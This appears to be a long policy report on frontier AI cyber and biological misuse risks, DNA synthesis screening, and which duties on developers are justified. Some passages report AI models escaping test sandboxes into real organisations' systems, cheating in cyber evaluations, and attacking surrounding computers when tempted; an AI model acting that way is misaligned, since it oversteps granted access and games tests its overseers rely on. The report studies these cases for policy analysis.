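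Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The search took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total, and turned up several dozen other findings. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. This is the closest thing to evidence that AI models help beginners, but it is an anecdote about software engineers at an AI company, who aren't typical beginners.

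Anthropic says it didn't train Mythos Preview specifically to hack. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, and AISI explained GPT-5.5's results similarly, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. This supports the argument that dangerous abilities can appear in general-purpose models without anyone aiming for them. It also means a developer can't easily avoid the risk just by not training a model to hack.

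### Was it really a leap?

This kind of attack requires finding a flaw and then exploiting it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence on both abilities in June and reached a different conclusion about each.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of tests into an index of how well models exploit flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equally good, partly because they had seen results for an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several older tests. The models' scores differed on newer, harder tests.

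AI models also appear to be helping people find many more software flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found 271 security bugs with Mythos Preview, after fixing 22 from an earlier search with Opus 4.6.

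But the organisations were also spending far more on searching. If a company triples its search budget and the model finds the same number of flaws per dollar, the total triples without the model being any better. A fair comparison would give an older model the same budget, but Epoch AI found no suitable public test that did this. The best counter-example is curl, heavily checked software whose maintainers had already used several AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, but only one was real, and it was minor. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more than the earlier tools had.

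The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, goes further and rejects outright the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. That seems too strong, because curl is close to the worst place to look for a difference. Epoch AI argues more persuasively that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. Those advantages still matter to an attacker, who would otherwise waste hours on false alarms and minor flaws.

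### Models from late 2026

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the rating means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development while it strengthened safeguards. It then released Astra widely on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026) but limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

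In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports the results of testing Astra with OpenAI on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Nobody had planted flaws in these systems, so the model sometimes had to discover new ones.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
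| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

Both models did better on "hard" challenges than on "medium" ones, so the labels seem to be only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. The overall increase is still large. Astra found new flaws in a widely used database system, a common browser and an up-to-date mobile device, although Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protections. Astra evaded detection 52% of the time, about the same as its predecessor's 51%. The added risk to organisations that monitor their networks closely may therefore be smaller than the other results suggest.

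Irregular found that Astra couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets, but OpenAI reports that in expert-led tests it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. The two teams used different targets, so both results may be right. However, the "Critical" definition requires a model to work without human intervention, and OpenAI doesn't explain how much its experts contributed. Its rating is best read as a cautious judgement that Astra can defeat some strong defences, but it doesn't prove that Astra can defeat all of them.

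Anthropic reported in September that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests, and Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, was better at finding flaws, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2, which customers can buy, uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but has extra safeguards against misuse (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

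All these scores can overstate or understate a model's hacking skill. AISI reported in July that it had seen models cheat in every one of its cyber evaluations, so some apparent successes may not reflect real skill. Testers also usually limit how much computing a model can use, and AISI found that recent models kept improving up to the limit, so they might have scored higher with more.

AI has also begun to find weaknesses in encryption. RSA, a common method of encrypting and signing data, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, guided by human experts, took only weeks to find two weaknesses in the older 1024-bit form of RSA, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*. One bypasses older protections on digital signatures, and the other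 concerns breaking keys in bulk. Most software flaws need one fix from one supplier, but everyone who still uses the old keys may have to replace them. The New York Times reported in early December that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. DeepMind's work is evidence of what experts can do with AI, but it is little evidence of what beginners can do, because specialists guided the agents.

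### What harm has AI actually caused?

Some of the clearest break-ins by AI models were accidental. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. AISI later found that agents in one of its tests had taken sustained action against real people and organisations.

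These cases show that models can get into live systems that nobody had prepared for a test, but they aren't evidence that models have helped criminals.

It isn't clear whether newer models are less likely to do this. When OpenAI gave its models tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding computers instead of completing a task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But AISI ran different simulations and found that Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to make unauthorised attempts to tamper with software that others rely on.

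Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). The amount stolen is more than 1% of Anthropic's rough estimate of what cybercrime costs in a year. According to Binance's investigation, which Futurism covered in November, the hackers' preparation took months and included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

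The AI tool hijacked in the attack belonged to Binance. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that hijacking this tool was the only new part of the attack and that the other steps needed no AI. If Segal is right, only part of the $6.3 billion should be counted as harm from AI, and the theft is weak evidence that frontier models make hackers more capable. It is better evidence that companies create a new way in for attackers when they give an AI tool access to valuable systems.

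If the thieves could have used an employee's account instead of Binance's AI tool, AI added little to the loss. If the tool was their only way past Binance's last defence, the exchange might not have lost the money without it. Public reports don't establish whether the thieves had another way. In either case, limiting what the tool could do would probably have done more to prevent the theft than making a chatbot refuse more requests from hackers.

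AI has also prevented some losses. Mythos Preview helped one bank in Project Glasswing stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. That is much less than the Binance theft, but most prevented attacks leave no loss to count.

### How fast must defenders be?

Many attackers wait for a software maker to publish a patch, work out which flaw it fixes, and attack systems that haven't installed it yet. Defenders used to have some time to install the patch first. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. In a 2020 analysis of 25 such flaws by the security company Mandiant, 16 took attackers a month or more to exploit. These figures come from *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study that tested how much faster AI could develop such exploits.

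Given 18 recent Firefox patches, Mythos Preview produced its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. Mozilla typically made such fixes public in its source code 19 days before sending them to users. For Windows, whose source code isn't public, the model exploited eight of 21 flaws for a total of $15,700, or about $2,000 per exploit. Microsoft's managed update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's devices and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

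An exploit is only part of an attack, because the attacker must also reach a target and avoid detection. The Windows exploits work only for someone who already has limited access to the machine, and the Firefox test covered the same single component as before. But writing exploits used to require scarce expertise, and now anyone with access to such a model can do it for a few thousand dollars.

Faster exploits affect careful and careless organisations differently. Suppose a bank installs a patch seven days after its release and a hospital takes 60 days. The table shows how many days each would be exposed.

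| | Exploit ready on day 30 | Exploit ready on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank (installs on day 7) | 0 days | 6 days |
| Hospital (installs on day 60) | 30 days | 59 days |

The hospital's exposure almost doubles, while the bank is exposed for the first time. The bank could cut its exposure to one day by installing patches on day 2. The hospital may not be able to patch that quickly, because medical devices and industrial controls often have fixed maintenance periods or depend on a supplier for updates.

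Software makers also have to produce the patches. By 22 May 2026, Project Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they considered serious in their own software, according to Anthropic's progress report of that date, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic had also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. It had reported about 530 serious flaws to them, of which 75 had been patched. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Across all levels of severity, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to a dashboard that Openwall (2026) quoted at the time.

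Fixes were still coming slowly over the summer. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the project's public records nearly five months after its launch. By then Anthropic had counted 26,153 findings, but its ledger listed only 202 as fixed. That is 0.8%, which is somewhat misleading because most of the findings had never reached a maintainer. Of the roughly 2,300 listed as reported or fixed, about 9% were fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches, a number Garrity couldn't reconcile with the ledger.

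Many of the findings were also less serious than they first appeared. Claude had rated 91.5% of one group of flaws as high or critical severity, but the software's maintainers rated only 51.3% of them that severely. Anthropic had earlier reported much closer agreement between the model and its security contractors. The maintainers know better how people use their software, so their ratings probably reflect the danger more accurately.

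Organisations fix flaws faster when they control the code. Businesses used another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The delay in fixing open-source software therefore seems to come mainly from a shortage of people to check reports and write fixes, and a model that is better at finding flaws could easily make that shortage worse. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund in August to help secure open-source software.

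### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run but think attackers could benefit first. They compare AI with fuzzers, older automated tools for finding flaws. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now use them routinely to secure important software. Mozilla also believes AI favours defenders, although Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, described his team's "vertigo" on seeing so many flaws at once.

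There are good reasons for this optimism. A software maker can search its code before releasing it, when attackers can't see it, and a single fix can protect millions of users. Each fix also leaves attackers one fewer flaw to find. But the optimism is justified only if companies don't add flaws faster than they remove them, and if customers install the fixes. It also applies only to attacks that exploit software flaws, and a patch would not have stopped the sham job interviews in the Binance case.

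Anthropic and OpenAI sell both powerful models and tools to defend against them, so they benefit if customers believe in both the danger and the remedy. AISI's results are more independent and confirm much of the danger, but nobody has yet tested the long-run prediction.

In the short run, how much a new model helps attackers depends a good deal on whether defenders get it first and use the time well. Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start in April 2026. AISI had found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, but cautioned that this lag might not apply to jumps as large as Mythos Preview's. If it does apply, attackers could have had a comparable model by about November, when many of the flaws Anthropic had found in open-source software probably still had no fix. At least 18 of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger had patches before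 Anthropic reported them, which suggests other people were already finding some of the same ones.

| | Next year or two | Longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Large software makers with early access | Probably gain, after a costly period of fixing | Gain, if they search new code before release |
| Organisations that install patches quickly | Uncertain, because exploits may arrive first | Probably gain from better software |
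| Organisations that patch slowly, or can't | Lose | Gain only if they replace or isolate old systems |

These are judgements rather than measurements, but the evidence is strongest for the bottom row. The simulated networks that Mythos Preview took over had weak security and nobody monitoring them, like the networks of many small organisations. These organisations might once have escaped attack because they weren't worth a skilled hacker's time. If an attack that used to take a specialist 20 hours costs $100 to run with a model, a criminal could profit from stealing only a few hundred dollars, and many more small businesses, schools and clinics would be worth attacking.

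## Would controls outside general-purpose models reduce these risks more?

A duty on AI developers is harder to justify if a cheaper control elsewhere would prevent the same harm. Someone trying to make a virus may have to order DNA from a supplier, and someone trying to break into a hospital's computers needs a weakness that the hospital hasn't fixed. Companies and governments can act at both points, whether or not the attacker used AI.

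### The argument for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute that contrasts two strategies. Nonproliferation means limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers, banning open-weight models or controlling chip exports. Resilience means preparing society so that a sudden increase in attackers' abilities is less likely to cause harm, and any harm is less severe.

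They object that nonproliferation becomes harder to enforce every year. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so a government would have to watch more and more people to keep that ability out of reach. The strategy can also fail suddenly if a thief copies the weights or someone finds a cheaper way to train a model. If most software relies on a few approved models, a weakness in one of them exposes everyone who uses it. They compare this to the 2000s, when computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

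To prevent biological attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor would control purchases of materials and equipment. They expect terrorists to find some use for language models, but they think bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about biological weapons is already online. To prevent cyberattacks, they would give defenders the best tools available, because a system's owner can search it for flaws before an attacker does.

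The comparison with the internet seems to understate what models add to the information people can find online. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, beginners with models were about three and a half times as accurate on hard biology questions as beginners without them. But Narayanan and Kapoor's practical conclusion could still be right, because a supplier that refuses a dangerous order stops the buyer whether the buyer learned what to order from a chatbot or a textbook.

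*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that a government should need an especially good reason to restrict an activity because of harm that hasn't happened yet, to put the burden on people who aren't responsible for the harm, or to bypass the normal process of making laws. The essay describes how the US government once controlled exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. The government eventually lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

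Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access to advanced models might help for a short time. They also explain that governments have neglected resilience because it needs legislators, several agencies and many private organisations to work together, whereas a president can restrict AI companies with one order. That is a fair explanation, but it also counts against relying on resilience alone, because the necessary defences may not get built.

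The two strategies overlap. Narayanan and Kapoor think several policies would help however AI develops, including transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. California's law already contains versions of all three. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore counts heavily against licences and bans on open-weight models, but hardly at all against most of the duties the US states have imposed.

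### Can limits on models buy time?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner agrees that trying indefinitely to keep dangerous abilities from spreading would be invasive and ineffective, but still sees a use for short, targeted limits. The first model with a given ability is expensive to build, and imitating it then becomes much cheaper. Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer", when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Developers can extend this period by keeping new models private for a while, and researchers can do so by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise presents adaptation as a complement to limits on models.

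The value of delaying attackers' access depends on how close defences are to being ready. Suppose attackers get a comparable open-weight model six months after defenders learn of a new ability. A software company that needs four months to fix its code finishes in time. One that needs eight months is exposed for two, and delaying attackers' access by another two months would eliminate that exposure. A reform that takes 29 months leaves a gap of 23 months, which the same delay would cut only to 21.

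The last case is realistic, because the US government will have taken 29 months to replace its rules on buying synthetic DNA. President Trump ordered the change in May 2025, and the new policy takes full effect in October 2027. By comparison, AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, which is too short a delay to make up for defences that governments start years too late.

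Toner acknowledges that the buffer could be too short if AI advances very quickly. The argument also applies only to misuse. Toner is much less confident that society could adapt in the same way to models that escape human control.

### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

A researcher who needs a particular piece of DNA usually sends its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. In synthesis screening, the company checks who the customer is and compares the order with "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If something looks wrong, the company can ask questions, refuse the order or report it. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, calls custom synthesis the main way a molecule designed on a computer becomes a physical one, so it is a natural place for a check.

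The US government first published guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010, as voluntary good practice, and revised it in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Biden's 2023 executive order then led to a framework that recipients of federal life-sciences funding had to follow when choosing a supplier. The White House released it on 29 April 2024, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers had to attest that they screened customers and sequences, reported suspicious orders to the FBI, kept records and met some basic information security requirements (*White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*).

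On 5 May 2025, Trump told agencies to revise or replace the framework. They missed the deadline by 15 months, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The White House issued the new policy on 5 November 2026. The summary of the main changes below is based on NTI and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

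| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a supplier screens | Mostly the supplier's own word | Orders must go through a screener that NIST, the federal standards body, has verified |
| Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory | Covered when sold | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities |
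| Records | Suppliers keep them | Suppliers keep them for at least eight years |
| Buyers covered | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding | The same group |

NIST will also red-team screeners and suppliers. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. These measures are considerably better than asking suppliers to vouch for themselves.

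The policy still doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, a gap CSET pointed out in 2023. NTI notes that suppliers who also serve customers the policy covers may choose to screen everybody, while those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, address screening. NTI wants legislators to combine them into one law that covers every supplier, and hopes the next Congress, which starts in January 2027, will pass it early in its term. Until such a law passes, a future administration could weaken the policy without Congress's approval.

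Support for a law is unusually broad. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies have an obvious interest in a rule that applies to others, but executives of US companies that make synthetic DNA signed too, and they would bear the cost. One reason, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, is that companies that already screen have to compete with those that don't, and a compulsory rule would shut companies that don't screen out of the world's largest market.

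Such a rule could therefore also influence suppliers abroad. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that access to US customers may spread screening faster than diplomacy would, and describes parallel efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a planned Biotech Act.

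### How much could screening achieve?

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets out targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. It also wants DNA to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy.

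Suppose that meeting these targets stopped 72% of dangerous orders (80% × 90%). In the invented four-step attack used earlier to explain threat models, AI raised the chance of success from 1% to 1.4%. If suppliers blocked 72% of attempts at the last step, those figures would fall to 0.28% and 0.39%. An attacker with AI would be less likely to succeed with the checks in place than an attacker without AI would be if there were no checks. The increase due to AI would also shrink, from 0.4 percentage points to about 0.11. A model safeguard that halved this increase would cost the developer as much as it would without the checks but prevent only 28% as much harm.

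Good screening would therefore weaken the case for expensive duties on developers, but the 72% figure is optimistic because it treats suppliers as interchangeable, when much depends on those that still don't screen. Screening also doesn't affect attacks that don't require custom-made DNA or RNA. CSET cautioned that lists of dangerous sequences are likely to be incomplete, and both Rivera and NTI want screeners tested against sequences designed by AI. Rivera adds that screening is one of the last opportunities to stop an attack, so other precautions should come before it.

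Screening therefore complements developers' safeguards on general-purpose models but can't yet replace them. It would also prevent some attacks that don't involve AI, which duties on AI companies could not do. Developers' tests can show which kinds of help people may soon get from a model, which helps governments judge how urgently to close the gaps.

### Specialised biological AI tools

Tools that predict or design proteins and genomes might help an expert make something worse than any known pathogen, whereas a chatbot might help a less skilled person do what an expert can already do. In the formula for added harm, a chatbot mainly affects the chance that an attempt succeeds, and a design tool could also increase H, the harm from a success. GovAI concluded that these tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need a separate policy.

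The same tools are valuable to medicine. Researchers have used them to design antibodies and antivenoms faster. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to three scientists for computational protein design and protein structure prediction.

University groups build many of these tools, partly because training them can be cheap. Biden's order set its threshold for biology models at 10²³ operations. At the 2024 price of roughly $70 million for 10²⁶ operations, that much training would cost about $70,000, which a research grant could cover.

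Some biosecurity experts therefore favour managed access. Users would run a tool on its developer's computers, and the developer would decide who gets an account and watch how they use it. Rivera gives three reasons for doubt:

- Academic groups can't afford to run such a service.
- Other scientists would find it harder to improve a tool or build on it.
- Nobody has specified the threats clearly enough to decide which tools need protection, or who should be allowed to use them.

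Rivera concluded in September 2025 that managed access was probably not the right approach for the tools available then, but might be right for later ones. US national laboratories could host the riskiest tools, which would deal with the first problem and perhaps ease the second.

Many developers resist restrictions even more strongly. At a workshop in January 2025, several protein designers argued that a design on a computer isn't a hazard until somebody makes it, and that finding a design that works takes extensive laboratory testing. Rivera replies that better tools could soon reduce the amount of testing, and that it is safer to catch a threat at the design stage than to wait for a physical one. The designers' point is a good reason to prioritise synthesis screening, but a less convincing reason to do nothing earlier, because screening still misses so much.

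Another option is to remove sensitive data before training. AISI tested this on open-weight protein models and reported in October 2026 that the filtering was effective and selective, but might not last if someone trained the model further. Filtering could suit university groups better than managed access, because they could still publish the weights.

General-purpose models complicate controls on specialised biological tools, because they can increasingly write and run the necessary software. Some developers publish a paper about a biological tool but keep part of the method, design or data private, to protect its commercial value or to prevent misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces ReproBAIT, a test built with SecureBio to measure whether leading coding agents can re-create published biological tools from limited information. AISI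 expects agents to get better at this as their coding and scientific reasoning improve. If they succeed, restricting access to the original tool would do little to prevent misuse.

Agents may also make existing biological tools easier to use. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents for RAND and found they could manage the initial steps of working with them. The study didn't establish that agents can design anything dangerous, and Lee and colleagues call for tests of that question. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how someone with no expertise in biology used a general-purpose coding agent to undo the safety precautions in an open biological model. This is only one case, and removing precautions is much easier than making a weapon, but it suggests that the developer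 of a biological tool can't secure it alone.

Controls on biological tools therefore depend partly on the companies that make general-purpose models. They can test whether their agents will rebuild or modify a restricted tool, and they can refuse or monitor such requests. These precautions won't stop an expert who can do the work without an agent, so the most dangerous tools would still need separate rules.

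The US government has so far left most of this work unregulated. In July 2026 it stopped funding research that makes biological agents more dangerous. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the ban covers proposals to make such an agent in the laboratory, even if the agent was designed on a computer. Purely computational research remains allowed unless it involves an "entity of concern", although an interagency group will monitor developments in AI and biology. Like synthesis screening, the ban applies when somebody tries to turn a design into something physical, and it covers only people seeking federal funding.

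### Fixing software and helping weak operators

The early internet gave attackers new abilities too, and teenagers were able to take down leading shopping and search sites. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that society responded by improving security rather than restricting access to computers. Software makers built safer browsers and operating systems, tested their code automatically and improved how they distributed patches. Some companies began paying "bug bounties" to outsiders who reported flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the transition was painful and that government help might have reduced the damage.

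These defences work best for organisations with the staff to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want bug bounties and AI-assisted testing to cover schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as well as technology companies.

Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), takes up part of this programme. Section 2 gave agencies 30 days from 2 June 2026 for most of its measures:

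- Officials had to prioritise the defence of military, national security and civilian government systems.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had to issue directives and guidance, expand services that support AI-based defence, and make security tools easier to obtain for state and local authorities and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Where appropriate, those tools can include the most capable AI models.
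- The Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA had to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with companies that volunteered to take part. It coordinates searches for software flaws, confirms which ones are real, and helps decide which to fix first and how to distribute the patches.
- The White House budget office had to find out whether existing grant programmes had money for developing AI that detects flaws.

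The order also gave the government's personnel office 60 days to widen its recruitment of cybersecurity specialists.

A clearinghouse would help reduce duplicated work, since different groups seem to be finding some of the same flaws. Sorting real and serious flaws from false alarms in one place would also save volunteer maintainers work. But somebody would still have to write the patches, and the main shortage in Project Glasswing was of capacity to do that. The grants provision is for finding flaws, and its money would come from existing programmes rather than new funding.

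Rural hospitals have a similar difficulty. A hospital that uses a free AI model to search its network might find 40 flaws in a weekend. If its only technician can fix two a week, the work will take 20 weeks, and a more capable model would only make the list longer. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to install a patch, but such an order doesn't bind the hospital. Paying for technicians, or for newer equipment that its maker still updates, would probably help more than access to a better model.

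In the long run, secure software and quick patching could replace some of the restrictions that developers place on hacking requests. Those restrictions also hinder defenders, and they do nothing about open-weight models that catch up within months. But defenders still depend on developers for warning and access. Nobody outside the company developing a new model knows what it can do until the company tests it and reports the results, and hospitals and utilities can use the best closed models only if the developers let them. A government therefore has a greater need for early notice of what attackers will soon have if it relies more on patching.

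## Which duties on developers do these risks justify?

Laws and proposals on frontier AI mostly draw on six duties: reporting on training and tests, testing for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights, putting safeguards on sensitive uses, reporting incidents, and submitting to outside audits. Whether a duty is justified depends on which risk it targets, how it would lower that risk, what evidence there is that it works, what burden it imposes, and whether a lighter duty would be enough. The answers often differ between biosecurity and cybersecurity.

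Published estimates of compliance costs are of limited use. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites older estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost, or as much as €400,000 for some types. Both estimates are for AI systems in general. For a frontier model that cost $300 million to build, 17% would be $51 million, while €400,000 would be well under 1% of the cost.

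The number of companies a rule covers probably matters more. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* reports that California officials' estimates of the first-year cost of compulsory privacy risk assessments ranged from $89 million to $354 million, depending on how many businesses they assumed the rule would cover. The Commerce Department expected its 2024 reporting rule to cover at most 15 AI companies. Paperwork for 15 rich companies is a small burden on society compared with duties that delay useful models or keep them from people who need them.

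### Reporting on training and tests

A report lowers the risk only if it leads somebody to act sooner.

This happened in cybersecurity in 2026. According to AISI, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed much greater hacking ability in April, which prompted international warnings. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reported that in June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, called on organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Biology has no equally quick response, but officials who learned that a model had begun to help beginners in the laboratory would have good reason to hurry a law on DNA screening.

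A voluntary system may not be enough. Those companies disclosed their models' abilities though no law on cyber reporting compelled them to, but not every developer is as open. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) noted that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without any public assessment against its own safety framework. Bommasani and colleagues also found that the industry had not settled on norms for transparency. A legal duty would mainly affect companies that would otherwise stay silent. The Commerce Department estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for the whole industry, which is easy to justify for both risks.

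### Testing for dangerous abilities

OpenAI gave SecureBio early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, and SecureBio sent its first findings four days later. It tested several versions, including one without the filters that normally scan questions and answers. That version refused only about 2% of a set of requests for help in getting past DNA suppliers' checks, although earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under the same conditions. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request, and it released the model on 17 November.

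The versions with full safeguards refused every request throughout, so the filters would probably have protected the public anyway. But the filters would have been the only protection against these requests, and a user might bypass them. The case is good evidence that an outside test can improve a model's safeguards within weeks, although OpenAI agreed to the test and acted on the result voluntarily.

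Other developers may not test at all. Before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in 2025, OpenAI retrained a copy to perform malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks but presented no comparable tests. A duty only to disclose tests, like the one in the 2023 executive order, would not have required them to run any.

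Biosecurity and cybersecurity risks need different tests. Simulated cyberattacks are fairly cheap to run. Written biology tests are also cheap, but they are a poor guide to laboratory success, and the best laboratory trial took more than a year. A law could reasonably require written tests before each release and have the large developers share the cost of regular laboratory trials. It should also require developers to contain their cyber tests, because some models have escaped from them into real companies' systems.

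Compulsory testing is therefore justified for both risks, provided that it applies only to models near the frontier or with other signs of danger.

### Protecting the weights

A developer can protect its weights by giving few employees access to them and by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, so copying them at 10 megabytes a second would take about 28 hours, which gives security staff some time to notice.

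The value of this protection depends on what a thief could download for free. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that in December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI's Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that in October the best open-weight model for cyber tasks was six to seven months behind. A thief who copied a released model would therefore gain a few months' head start. That would be very useful to a hacker trying to exploit flaws before defenders fix them, but less useful to a group that needs years to prepare a biological attack.

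An unreleased model is worth more to a thief than a released one. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open-weight models could be further behind the companies' best work than the measured lag. If an unreleased model could guide a beginner through making a virus, and no open-weight model could, security would be one of the few barriers left. The case for strict security is therefore strongest before release, and for models well ahead of anything people can download.

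It is hard to know how well a company's security works, because a company that hasn't noticed a theft looks the same from outside as a secure one. Any company that can train a frontier model should be able to afford to keep out ordinary criminals. Keeping out a foreign intelligence service could cost far more and slow down the company's own researchers. A legal minimum that rises with a model's measured abilities would make more sense than requiring the highest level of security for every model. The three US states require large developers only to describe their approach to security, which would be enough for a model no better than open models, but not for one well ahead of them.

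### Safeguards and identity checks

SecureBio's results show that safeguards on a hosted model can work well against one kind of biological request. In an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, however, nearly 90% of the beginners who used models gave no sign that safeguards had hindered them. The two results aren't directly comparable, because SecureBio's figures come from one narrow set of requests and the beginners worked on a wide range of tasks.

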